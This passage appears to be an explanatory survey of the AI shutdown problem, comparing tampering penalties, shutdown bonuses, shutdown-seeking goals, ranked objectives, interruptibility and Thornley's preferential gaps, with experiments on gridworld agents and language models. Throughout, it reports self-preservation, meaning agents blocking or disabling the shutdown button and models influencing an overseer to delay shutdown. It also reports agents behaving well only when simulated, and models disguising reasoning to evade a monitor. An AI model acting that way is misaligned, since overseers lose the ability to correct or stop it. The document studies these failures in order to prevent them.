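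A model may also recognise a button with a price list as a test, which could change its behaviour. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the episodes where it failed to comply under the original instructions, and in 89% of those where it failed to comply despite the warning. Tests built from recorded work sessions can be less obvious. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 79% for sessions with real developers, compared with 95% and 97% for the two sets of benchmark tasks.

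## Repairing the design with a strict preference or a fixed rule

A tie has a margin of zero, so the general repair is to replace it with an inequality. The agent should prefer leaving its shutdown button alone by more than the errors in its utilities could change. Some designs give the agent such a preference, and others impose a fixed rule that applies whatever it prefers. (Uncertainty about what people want can also create a margin, as in the off-switch game, and a preferential gap removes the need for an exact tie.)

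### How large a penalty has to be

The simplest way to create the inequality is to penalise tampering. By the earlier formula for the gain from tampering, an agent whose compensation term is slightly wrong will leave the button alone if

penalty > size of the error × change in the probability of a press + any side benefit

In the running example, the change in probability is 0.5. If the compensation could be off by 0.1 and blocking the button frees memory worth 0.01, the penalty must be more than 0.06. A designer who doesn't know how often people will press the button can assume the largest possible change, 1, and set the penalty above 0.11. Training may not produce the intended penalty, so the smallest penalty it might produce must exceed the threshold.

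The penalty also has to be larger if the agent has many ways to tamper. In the earlier example with 99 ways to tamper and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, a penalty of 0.1 kept the agent away from the button only about 8% of the time. A penalty of 0.5 would raise that to about 99%.

A penalty can be much smaller if the agent also has a compensation term. In the running example, shutdown without compensation is worth 2 and the task is worth 10, so blocking the button gains the agent 4 and the penalty has to exceed 4. With compensation accurate to within 0.1, a penalty above 0.05 is enough if there are no side benefits. But if the error is always 1% of the task's value, a task worth 1,000 would need a penalty above 5. A penalty that was adequate in training may therefore be too small when the agent takes on a more valuable task.

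### Whether training can produce the penalty

Thornley doubts that training can give an agent an aversion to tampering that is general enough and strong enough. Suppose trainers let an agent block someone's access to the shutdown button and give it less reward whenever it does. The agent eventually stops, but it may have learned only to avoid that kind of blocking. It could still talk people out of pressing the button, build a decoy button, or create versions of itself that ignore the real button. Trainers could penalise each of these, but they would not know whether the agent had learned to avoid tampering in general or only to avoid the penalised actions.

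The aversion might also be too weak. An agent that leaves the button alone throughout training could later find an opportunity far more valuable than any it had met before. Thornley's Third Theorem shows why this is a problem for patient agents. An agent is patient if it would accept a certain loss now for a large enough gain later, and would give up a gain of the same size now to avoid a large enough loss later. The theorem assumes Transitivity, Completeness and Option Set Independence, and that the agent judges a course of events only by how well it does at each step and when it shuts down. Under these assumptions, a patient agent will either accept the loss now to avoid a later shutdown, or give up the gain now to cause one.

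The proof starts with an agent that ranks carrying on at least as high as shutting down. The agent prefers carrying on with the loss now and the gain later to simply carrying on, so by transitivity it also prefers carrying on with the loss and the gain to shutting down. If it instead ranks shutting down at least as high as carrying on, the same reasoning shows that it will give up something now to get shut down.

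For example, an agent that discovers facts might expect a shutdown after the first step unless it spends that step preventing one. If it looks for facts instead, it finds 50 and then shuts down. If it prevents the shutdown, it finds none in the first step but 101 in the second, and it might prefer that outcome. If it simply counts facts, a penalty for tampering would have to be worth more than 51 facts to stop it.

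This theorem, like the Second Theorem, does not apply to an agent with a compensation term. For other agents, a designer could reduce the problem by making them less patient, but that would also make them less useful. Thornley says the question is then whether tampering will always require the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

### A bonus for accepting shutdown

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to discourage every form of tampering without listing them. A simple grid world illustrates the problem. To reach a target, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. With no safeguards, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designer bans refusals, the agent detours to press the button. If the designer rewards shutdown, the agent loops back over the tile to trigger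 a request.

Hudson's solution starts by letting the agent refuse a shutdown or any other update without penalty. The agent then prefers refusing to any form of tampering that would lower its reward, including forms the designer never thought of. Next, the designer replaces the agent's reward with one that immediately gives it, for each action, the long-run value expected under its original goal if it refused all updates, whether or not it actually refuses. The agent also gets a small fixed bonus for accepting updates. It cares only about this immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its future ones.

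Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and blocking the button lowers the value of the task by 0.1. The rewards in the running example are then:

| | Refuses shutdown | Accepts shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 10 | 10.5 |
| Blocks the button | 9.9 | 10.4 |

The agent leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown. Both rewards in each row use the same prediction, so any error in that prediction cancels and the bonus determines whether the agent accepts. The bonus adds a margin to what would otherwise be a structural tie.

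But the bonus doesn't help the agent choose between the rows. The agent loses only 0.1 by blocking the button, so it would block if it overestimated the value of the task after blocking by more than 0.1. If it lost nothing by blocking, leaving the button alone and blocking it would be tied again. Hudson accepts this and says that developers must ensure the agent loses at least a little by disrupting the update channel.

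The method produced the intended behaviour in Hudson's grid-world experiments. In another experiment, putting the idea in the prompt greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down. This is encouraging, but a prompt doesn't establish what reward a model has learned or how large its bonus for accepting shutdown is.

### An agent that wants to shut down

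A designer could instead make shutdown the agent's only final goal. Goldstein and Robinson propose this in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). They suggest making the agent useful by putting barriers between it and shutdown. For example, the designer could lock the shutdown button in a safe and give the agent access once it has completed its tasks. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down, so the safe also acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

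The goal of being shut down tolerates large errors because it doesn't require balancing two values exactly. If shutdown is worth 14 to the agent and the best alternative is worth 10, the agent still seeks shutdown unless the gap between them is wrong by more than 4. Goldstein and Robinson think that training an agent to value shutdown would be much easier than training the precise weighting needed for indifference. They suggest rewarding the agent each time it presses a shutdown button in training.

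Training could still teach the agent the wrong goal. It might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, which would give it a reason to disable the button and keep pressing it. It might also learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down. It might even regard every copy of itself as part of itself and try to destroy them all, which is less likely but more serious.

The main objection comes from Soares and colleagues, who worry that such an agent would manipulate or frighten people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a problem with the barriers, and that developers can correct it because the agent's failures end in shutdown. Suppose an agent meant to draw cute animals starts drawing disturbing ones so that someone will turn it off. Its developers can shut it down and change the next version's environment so that misbehaving is a worse route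 to shutdown than doing the work. They might, for instance, shut down a misbehaving agent slowly, leaving it too little computing power to keep manipulating anyone but delaying the full shutdown it wants.

This reply is convincing when the provocation is a disturbing picture, but weaker when the quickest way to provoke a shutdown is to cause serious harm, because the developers learn about the flaw only after the harm has happened. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that it may be impossible to design adequate barriers for a superintelligent agent. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents mainly to test the development process and giving deployed systems other goals, though the deployed systems would then lack the tripwire. A shutdown-seeking agent may also resist attempts to change its goal, because the change would make shutdown less likely.

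### Ranking safety above the task

Another way to get a margin is to rank the agent's objectives, so that it never trades safety for performance. But under a completely strict ranking, a lower objective matters only when the higher ones are exactly equal. If the safety objective contains any noise, one action will almost always look safest, and the agent will take it however useless it is. Practical methods therefore allow some slack. In an example from *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a user asks for a journey at most 20% slower than the fastest possible one, which leaves room for other objectives. The paper adds that one such method depends on learning the true values of actions, which training can't guarantee.

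Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses weights instead. In this version of the off-switch game, the robot is an assistant that can also send the human messages. Its total utility is a weighted sum of five objectives:

- Deference: 1 for waiting, and −1 for acting at once or turning itself off.
- Switch access: 0 if the off switch remains as available as before, and down to −1 if not.
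- Truthfulness: 1 if every message is true, and −1 otherwise.
- Low impact: 0 if the assistant preserves future options, and down to −1 if not.
- The task: anything between −B and B.

Call the weights w1 to w5, each smaller than the one before. Theorem 1 states that every optimal assistant waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and keeps its impact as low as possible, and pursues the task only within those limits, provided that

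w1 > w3 + w4/2 + B × w5

w3 > w4/2 + B × w5

w4 > 2B × w5 / c

Here c is the size of the smallest impact penalty that an action can incur. The first condition makes the worst result of waiting better than the best result of not waiting. An assistant gets w1 − w3 − w4 − B × w5 if it waits but also lies, has the greatest possible impact, and fails completely at the task. An assistant that doesn't wait gets at most −w1 + w3 + B × w5.

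If the task is worth between −10 and 10, with a weight of 1, and c is 1, then weights of 80, 60, 40 and 30 for the four safety objectives meet all the conditions. If the smallest impact penalty were 0.01 instead, the weight on low impact would have to exceed 2,000, and the three weights above it would have to be even larger. Nayebi suggests avoiding this by rounding impact penalties up to fixed steps or ignoring very small ones.

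Theorem 2 covers objectives that the assistant has learned imperfectly. The probability that it fails to wait, lies or has more impact than necessary is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × largest error in the total utility)

where C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. It is 1/6 for the weights above. If the amount in brackets is 0.4, the probability of failure is at most about 7%, and if it is 6 or more, the bound is useless. The assistant's reliability therefore declines gradually as the errors grow, whereas an exact tie can break at the first error.

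Larger weights help less than they seem to, because they also magnify errors in the safety objectives. With a weight of 80, an error of 0.01 in the deference objective changes the total by 0.8, which is enough to raise the bound to 53%. Multiplying all four safety weights by the same factor can't bring the bound below about 23%. The theorem also requires a limit on the largest error in any possible situation, but training usually controls only the average error.

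The guarantee becomes much weaker when the assistant makes many decisions. Theorem 3 requires each margin to exceed everything the assistant might gain or lose later. Nayebi states that larger weights can achieve this if the discount factor is below 1/2, or 1/3 for low impact. But the weights also have to stay in order, and with the conditions above, all the margins can be large enough only if the discount factor is below 0.1. The assistant would then value a reward one step later less than a tenth as much as one now, and Thornley's argument implies that an agent this impatient would be of little use. At such discount factors, the error bound also contains a multiplier that exceeds a billion after ten decisions. For more patient agents, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards, but clipping every step equally would shrink the margins along with the later rewards.

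The design also requires a lot of the operator, because the assistant waits for approval before every action. It keeps waiting even if the operator often makes mistakes, which is an advantage over a robot that defers only because it is uncertain. But if the operator approves everything, the assistant will carry out harmful plans too.

### Overriding the agent's choice

A fixed rule avoids the need to balance utilities. The designer can program the agent to shut down on command whatever its utilities are, so no error in them affects what happens once the command arrives. Carey compares systems with and without such an override in the small game described earlier. A sign error leads one system in ten to value an action at up to 54 when it may lose its owners 50. Without the override, the faulty system ignores an order to stop, and no instructions give the owners a positive expected result.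 With the override, the owners can tell the system to take the safe option and to shut down if it does anything else. They then get 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

The override applies only in states where someone can give the command. When Carey adds a route around those states, the faulty system takes it, and the owners again can't expect to gain. The system accounts for the override while still maximising its faulty reward everywhere else, so it has an incentive to avoid the button. Carey suggests that safety should depend on a small module that people can verify, rather than on the system's whole set of beliefs and values. An override could be such a module, but only if the system has no way around it or no incentive to find one.

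### Keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong try to remove that reason by changing how the agent learns. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts down the robot if it is outside and carries it in. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator never wanted that.

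They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, not as part of its environment. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it learns to act as well as it could if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether this happens depends on how the agent updates its estimate of an action's value. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the estimate towards different targets:

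Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action taken

If an interruption forces the agent to stop, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action the agent could have taken, so the interruption doesn't make the situation look worse. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action, so the agent learns to avoid places where interruptions happen.

Orseau and Armstrong prove this difference with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can earn 0.9 each time it stays in the first state, or 1 by moving to the second. There it can earn another 1 unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 if they occur at least half the time. Staying is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay when interruptions are that frequent. A small change to the update fixes this by using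 an action drawn from the agent's own policy after an interruption, instead of the forced one.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested these methods in a grid world where the agent could disable its off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa similar to the corrected one left the switch alone. Standard Sarsa disabled it, and so did an evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward.

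In another of their experiments, a supervisor simulated the agent and stopped it if it exploited a flaw in its reward during the simulation. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor always caught it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behavior arguably preferable because it makes the flaw obvious.

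This approach protects against any error in the value of shutdown, because that value never enters the agent's calculations. It leaves several other errors uncovered:

- Side benefits: the agent has no preference for leaving the button alone, so it will disable the button for any side benefit, however small.
- Real damage: an agent that ignores changes to its actions also ignores harmful ones. In another grid world, Q-learning drank whisky for a small reward although its later actions then became partly random. The methods that disabled the off switch avoided the whisky.
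- Misclassified interruptions: the method works only if the learning process treats an interruption as a change to the agent's actions. Hudson points out that it requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals.
- Incomplete learning: the proof for Q-learning guarantees good behaviour only in the limit, in a finite world where the agent can always get from any state to any other and keeps exploring forever.

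Because agents need to explore, interruptions also can't be completely reliable at first. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the probability of obeying an interruption has to start below 1 and approach 1 over time. This is awkward for a safety mechanism, since new agents are the most likely to need stopping. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, including policy-gradient methods, can be made safe as easily, so their result doesn't cover one of the most common ways of training agents.

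### How the repairs compare

| Repair | Error it tolerates | Cost to usefulness | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for tampering | Compensation errors smaller than the penalty divided by the change in the probability of a press | Small, unless the agent also avoids harmless actions near the button | The agent finds a form of tampering that it hasn't learned to avoid, or a gain larger than the penalty |
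| Bonus for accepting shutdown | Any error common to accepting and refusing; other errors up to the bonus | Small in theory, but the agent needs good predictions of what would happen if it refused | Tampering that costs nothing, or that the agent overrates |
| Shutdown as the only goal | Any error smaller than the gap between shutdown and its alternatives | High if the agent gets past the barriers before doing its work | The agent provokes people into shutting it down, or resists a change of goal |
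| Ranked objectives | Errors that are small compared with the gaps between the weights | High, because a person must approve every action | Errors in the safety objectives, and weak guarantees over many decisions |
| Hard-coded override | Any error in the utilities, once the command arrives | Low | The agent avoids the states where the override applies |
| Learning that ignores interruptions | Any error in the value of shutdown | Low, but the agent doesn't prepare for interruptions | Side benefits of disabling the button, and training methods that the proofs don't cover |

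## Repairing the design with a preferential gap

A strict preference protects the shutdown button only while it outweighs what the agent could gain by tampering. Thornley proposes giving the agent a preferential gap between shutting down early and shutting down late, which doesn't require two numbers to match.

### Why small improvements do not close a gap

Someone can prefer tea with a biscuit to plain tea but have no preference between coffee and either kind of tea. No single utility function fits these preferences, because coffee would need the same utility as both kinds of tea, and the two teas would then have to be equal in utility.

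In 1985, the philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options, where neither is better and one could improve without becoming better than the other. Ruth Chang gave a similar case in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). A cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to someone than a cup of tea, and slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. Raz held that such options can't be compared, while Chang argued that they can be, and are "on a par". A designer doesn't need to settle whether the options are comparable, because shutdown depends on how the agent chooses.

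One way to model a gap is to give the agent several utility functions and let it prefer an option only when every function scores that option higher. Suppose an agent can discover facts in either a short life or a long one, and each fact is worth 1. One function adds 5 to the value of every long life and the other subtracts 5, which makes the gap ten facts wide. A short life with 3 facts scores 3 on both functions. A long life with 3 facts scores 8 and −2, so the agent has no preference between them. A fourth fact in the long life would break an exact tie, but here it only raises the scores to 9 and −1, and the agent still has no preference. With 9 facts, the long life scores 14 and 4, and the agent prefers it.

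Thornley's Second Theorem, which limited an agent to 6 ties in 36 pairs of lives, assumes Completeness. An agent with preferential gaps violates Completeness, so it can lack a preference in all 36 pairs and still prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to meet two conditions:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of lives of the same length.
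- The agent has no preference between any two lives of different lengths.

The length of a life is the time until the agent receives a shutdown signal. A robot that a car has wrecked can therefore have the same length of life as one that crossed safely, so a robot deciding when to cross still has a reason to wait for a gap in the traffic.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. The agent's preferences let it pursue goals, while its lack of preference between some options is meant to keep it from resisting shutdown even if those goals are bad, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

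Real agents are rarely certain how long they will run, so they choose between gambles. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, the agent has preferences only between gambles with the same possible lengths, though the probabilities of those lengths can differ.

The next step is a condition that an agent won't pay to change the probabilities of outcomes when it has no preference between them. Imagine an ice cream shop where a wheel picks your flavour and you have no preference between any of the flavours. If the server offered to make one flavour more likely for a dollar, you would decline. Thornley expects competent agents to behave the same way, partly because training would penalise an agent that paid a barista to hand it the left one of two identical coffees.

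The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that makes paperclips and can resist an early shutdown by giving up one paperclip.

| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Probability of early shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
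| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both columns, so the agent allows it.

Often one option is better for a short life and another for a long one. With a few more assumptions, Thornley derives a rule for these cases:

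value of a gamble = sum, over the possible lengths, of its expected utility given that length

Allowing shutdown is worth 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting is worth 0 + 2 = 2. These sums don't include the probabilities of the lengths. The agent behaves like someone who is certain they can't affect when they will die but still makes plans. Suppose the agent can earn a user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and the second is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

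Under this rule, the error that breaks a compensation term cancels out. If training makes the agent overvalue every short life by 5, allowing shutdown is worth 9 and resisting is worth 7, so the difference is still 2. With a compensation term, a similar error is multiplied by the probability of a press, which the agent can change by tampering.

The sum needs a common scale for lives of different lengths. Thornley would set it by training the agent to be exactly indifferent between certain gambles. An error in this indifference is less serious than one in a compensation term, because it changes how much weight the agent gives each length but doesn't make the agent care how likely each length is.

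### Why the agent would not resist at random

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long lives need not choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Resisting might fail, and an agent that allows shutdown might keep running anyway, so either option could lead to a short or a long life. The agent therefore compares the two options at each length, and allows shutdown whenever resisting would require it to give something up.

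This answer requires the agent never to assign zero probability to a possible length. Thornley argues that competent agents won't assign zero, because an agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way can never raise a probability from zero, whatever evidence it sees.

A theorem that the economist David Schmeidler proved in 1971 explains why something has to go wrong at a point like this. Suppose an agent's preferences are transitive, it has at least one strict preference, and its options vary without breaks. If it also has gaps, its preferences can't be continuous in both of these ways:

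- A strict preference survives every small enough change to the options.
- If the agent ranks one option at least as high as another all along a converging sequence, it does so at the limit too.

A gap therefore moves the sudden changes in behaviour somewhere else. In Thornley's design, they occur where a probability reaches zero. The agent prefers a guaranteed long life with 4 facts to a guaranteed long life with 3. If the second option instead has a one in a billion chance of a short life, the possible lengths differ and the preference disappears. A designer should check that the agent doesn't round tiny probabilities down to zero.

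### Training an agent to vary the length of its life

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents by lowering the reward for repeating a length. The agent runs through the same environment many times in a series. In each run, it earns the value it collects divided by the most it could have collected in a life of that length, so the best short life and the best long life both earn 1. The trainers then multiply this by

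λ^(times the agent has already chosen this length − average times it has chosen each length)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9. A length that the agent has chosen more often than average earns less, and a neglected one earns more.

The agent must not be able to see or remember its earlier choices. The table gives the expected total reward for a series of two runs with two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, assuming the agent always does as well as it can within each length.

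| How the agent chooses | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same length | 1.949 |
| At random, 55% to 45% | 2.0009 |
| At random, 50% to 50% | 2.0014 |
| Remembers its first choice and switches | 2.054 |

An agent that remembered its earlier choices would do best by switching between lengths, so it would never need to choose at random. In any standard environment where the agent can observe everything relevant, at least one best policy involves no randomness. When the trainers hide the earlier choices, the agent does best by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises expected reward chooses all lengths equally often and does as well as possible within each.

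The table also shows that the reward only weakly enforces an even split. A 55/45 policy loses only about 0.0005, so training could easily leave a bias of that size.

### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues first tried the method on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. By default a run lasts four steps, and pressing a button adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary one, each for 131,072 runs.

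The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always picks the same length and 1 if it picks each of two lengths half the time. The usefulness score is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. The agents with the new reward averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while the ordinary agents averaged 0.20 and 0.94.

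Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended this to neural networks, using 976 training grids and 200 unseen test grids. With two standard training algorithms, neutrality on the test grids was 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0 for agents trained with ordinary rewards. Usefulness was also 11% and 18% higher. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids. This remains a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that the drop in usefulness from the training grids to the test grids was 49% and 35% smaller than for the ordinary agents. On the training grids, the ordinary agents were more useful with one algorithm (0.947 against 0.886) and slightly less useful with the other (0.911 against 0.921).

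### Experiments with language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on written versions of the grids. On 1,000 test questions, it chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times, and it never chose a worse one. An ordinarily trained model chose the best long option every time.

They then asked 100 questions in which the model could influence a human overseer to delay its shutdown. In one, doing nothing gives a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the overseer changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but the coins fall to 8 and 30. The expected number of coins rises from 23.5 to 24.5, even though the model gets fewer coins whether shutdown comes early or late. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the new one 47%. Because 47% is so close to half,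 training could simply have made the model more random.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this explanation with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo, each with a better and a worse option for both a short life and a long one. They then tested the models on 500 new questions of the same kind, and on 500 in which a model could make a late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score for every length of life.

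| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long life | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Mean probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions where paying was the likelier choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

More randomness alone would have moved the probability of paying towards 0.5. For both models, the probability fell well below 0.5, although training never included a question about paying to change probabilities. This is the best evidence so far that the step from lives to gambles works in practice.

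The theory, however, predicts a probability of zero, far below 0.30. A model that paid 30% of the time, independently at each opportunity, would have a 97% chance of paying at least once in ten opportunities. Lowering the temperature would help, because an option chosen 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 would be chosen 0.02% of the time at 0.1.

Three sets of 200 control questions gave mixed results. Qwen tended to influence shutdown when doing so improved the score at every length, split close to 50/50 when it made no difference to the scores, and tended not to when it lowered them. Llama tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its scores, so it may have learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown. Both models answered multiple-choice questions without doing any of the work, and the main test only offered them later shutdowns, so it couldn't detect whether they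 would give something up for earlier ones.

### When the agent learns the gap only approximately

An agent that picks long lives 55% of the time still scores 0.993 for neutrality. Thornley and colleagues argue that such a bias is harmless. They reason that it would be foolish for someone to decide by flipping a biased coin and then pay to bias it further, because they could have skipped the coin and picked the option they wanted. Cullen and colleagues likewise count a 70/30 split as a lack of preference, since an agent that preferred one option would be deliberately choosing the worse one 30% of the time.

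This is convincing if the agent chooses to randomise, but noise can also make its choices random. In the temperature formula, a preference of 0.02 for long lives at a temperature of 0.1 produces the same 55/45 split. The bonus test distinguishes the two cases, because a small bonus changes the split only if there is no preferential gap.

The trained agent might also ignore the probabilities only partly. Suppose it gives a weight of w to ordinary expected utility and the rest to the average of its utilities across two lengths. If blocking the button loses the same amount of utility at either length, then

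gain from blocking = w × change in probability × (value of long life − value of short life) − cost

In the paperclip example, the change in probability is 0.8, a long life is worth 2 more than a short one, and the cost of tampering is 1. The agent allows shutdown as long as w is below 62.5%, so it can learn the rule quite badly and still be safe. If the cost were 0.01, the limit would be about 0.6%. If the cost were 1 but a long life were worth 100 more than a short one, the limit would be 1.25%. The formula has the same form as the one for an error in the compensation term, and the margin again depends on the cost of tampering.

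If the agent loses nothing by blocking the shutdown button, the exact tie returns. Thornley's rule gives the agent complete preferences between gambles with the same possible lengths, so blocking the button and leaving it alone have equal value, and any side benefit decides between them. In Thornley's example, an agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the button because the site is convenient. Thornley suggests having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident, and adding even a weak aversion to resisting shutdown. Combining this aversion with Thornley's rule is promising, because a penalty for tampering can be much smaller when the agent mostly ignores the value of a longer life.

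A gap can also be too narrow. The agent with two utility functions ignored small improvements but preferred a long life once it offered 9 facts. People's gaps are similar, since enough money would settle most choices between two careers. Thornley's second condition requires a gap that no improvement can close, and an agent trained only on modest differences might not learn such a gap.

Thornley and colleagues left out the step that makes the best short and long lives earn the same reward, to test how well training copes with unequal rewards. One coin was always worth 1, and the other ranged from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 is a weak standard, because an agent that picks one length 89% of the time meets it. The range also depends on λ. When λ is 0.9, a length worth ten times as much remains the more rewarding choice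 until the agent has picked it about 22 more times than the other. When λ is 0.5, the difference needed is only 3 to 4 picks, so training with a lower λ tolerates larger differences in reward. But Cullen and colleagues found that a low λ in a long series can make the rewards extreme and training unstable.

### Money pumps

The best-known objection to gaps is that they leave an agent open to a money pump, a series of trades that ends with the agent holding something worse than it had at the start. Suppose an agent starts with a long life and 4 facts. It has no preference between that and a short life with 3 facts, so it may trade one for the other. It also has no preference between the short life and a long life with 3 facts, so it may trade again. It has then lost a fact and gained nothing. An agent that foresaw this might remove its gaps to protect itself, which would also remove its neutrality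 about shutdown.

Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. For example, it could refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up. After swapping the long life with 4 facts for the short one, it would decline the long life with 3 facts. Some philosophers consider this irrational because they think past options shouldn't affect present choices. Thornley answers that a designer only needs the agent to be able to choose this way.

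The drawback of this reply is that, after the first swap, the agent acts as if it preferred the short life to the long one with 3 facts. As it gives up more options, it behaves more and more like an agent without gaps, and Thornley has acknowledged that it is unclear how much of a problem this will be. It should matter less in deployment if every gamble has the same possible lengths, because the agent has no gaps between such gambles.

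### Conflict with the Independence axiom

Thornley's agent also violates Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom states that mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison, with the same probability, doesn't change which side the agent prefers. Compare these gambles:

- A 10% chance of a long life with 4 facts and a 90% chance of a short life with 4.
- A 90% chance of a long life with 4 facts and a 10% chance of a short life with 3.

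The agent prefers the first gamble, because the long lives are equally good and its short life is better. Both gambles include a 10% chance of a long life with 4 facts. Without that shared chance, the agent has no preference between the remaining options, which are a certain short life and a gamble that could end in either length, but Independence requires it to prefer the short life.

Keeping Independence would defeat the purpose of the design. The agent with two utility functions satisfies the axiom. Suppose its short and long lives both contain 3 facts, and blocking the button raises the chance of a long life from 50% to 100% but loses 0.1 facts. Blocking then gains 2.4 under one function and loses 2.6 under the other, so the agent has no preference and may block the button at random. A gap between lives is therefore not enough, and the agent also needs Thornley's condition against accepting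 a loss to shift probabilities.

The agent can still gain by making its shutdown depend on news, as the agent with a compensation term did. In one of Thornley's examples, it can build a robot that resists shutdown only if a coin toss goes well, which raises the average result among its longer lives. If the good result is worth an extra 3, the agent would accept a loss of up to about 0.4 at each length to build the robot. Thornley expects such devices to involve a larger loss in practice, and expects the agent to be open about any it builds, because hiding them would use more resources.

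### What the gap costs in performance

Thorstad objects that the agent reasons like someone who refuses to pay taxes because they will have more money if they don't pay, whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, an agent that considers each length of life separately ignores the benefits of living longer.

In Thorstad's example, a run on a grid lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. The neutral agent's loss grows without limit as the extra coins become more valuable, but it can't exceed half of what the ordinary agent collects when there are two possible lengths and the neutral agent picks each equally often. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't include this loss.

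The loss can be much larger when the agent chooses between gambles. Thornley describes an agent that can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100. Working is worth about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but stealing pays a dollar more at each length, so the agent steals. It makes a similar mistake with the betting tickets described earlier, taking one worth 0.1 on average over one worth 0.8.

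Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down. They can then retrain it to value honesty, so that stealing is worth less to it however long it runs before shutdown. This works for mistakes that people notice and can reverse, but the first theft will already have happened, and some first mistakes could be far worse. The design should reduce performance only slightly in jobs where early shutdown is unlikely whatever the agent does. It will reduce performance a lot where the agent has to keep its operator's trust, because the agent gives no weight to the chance that bad work will get it shut down.
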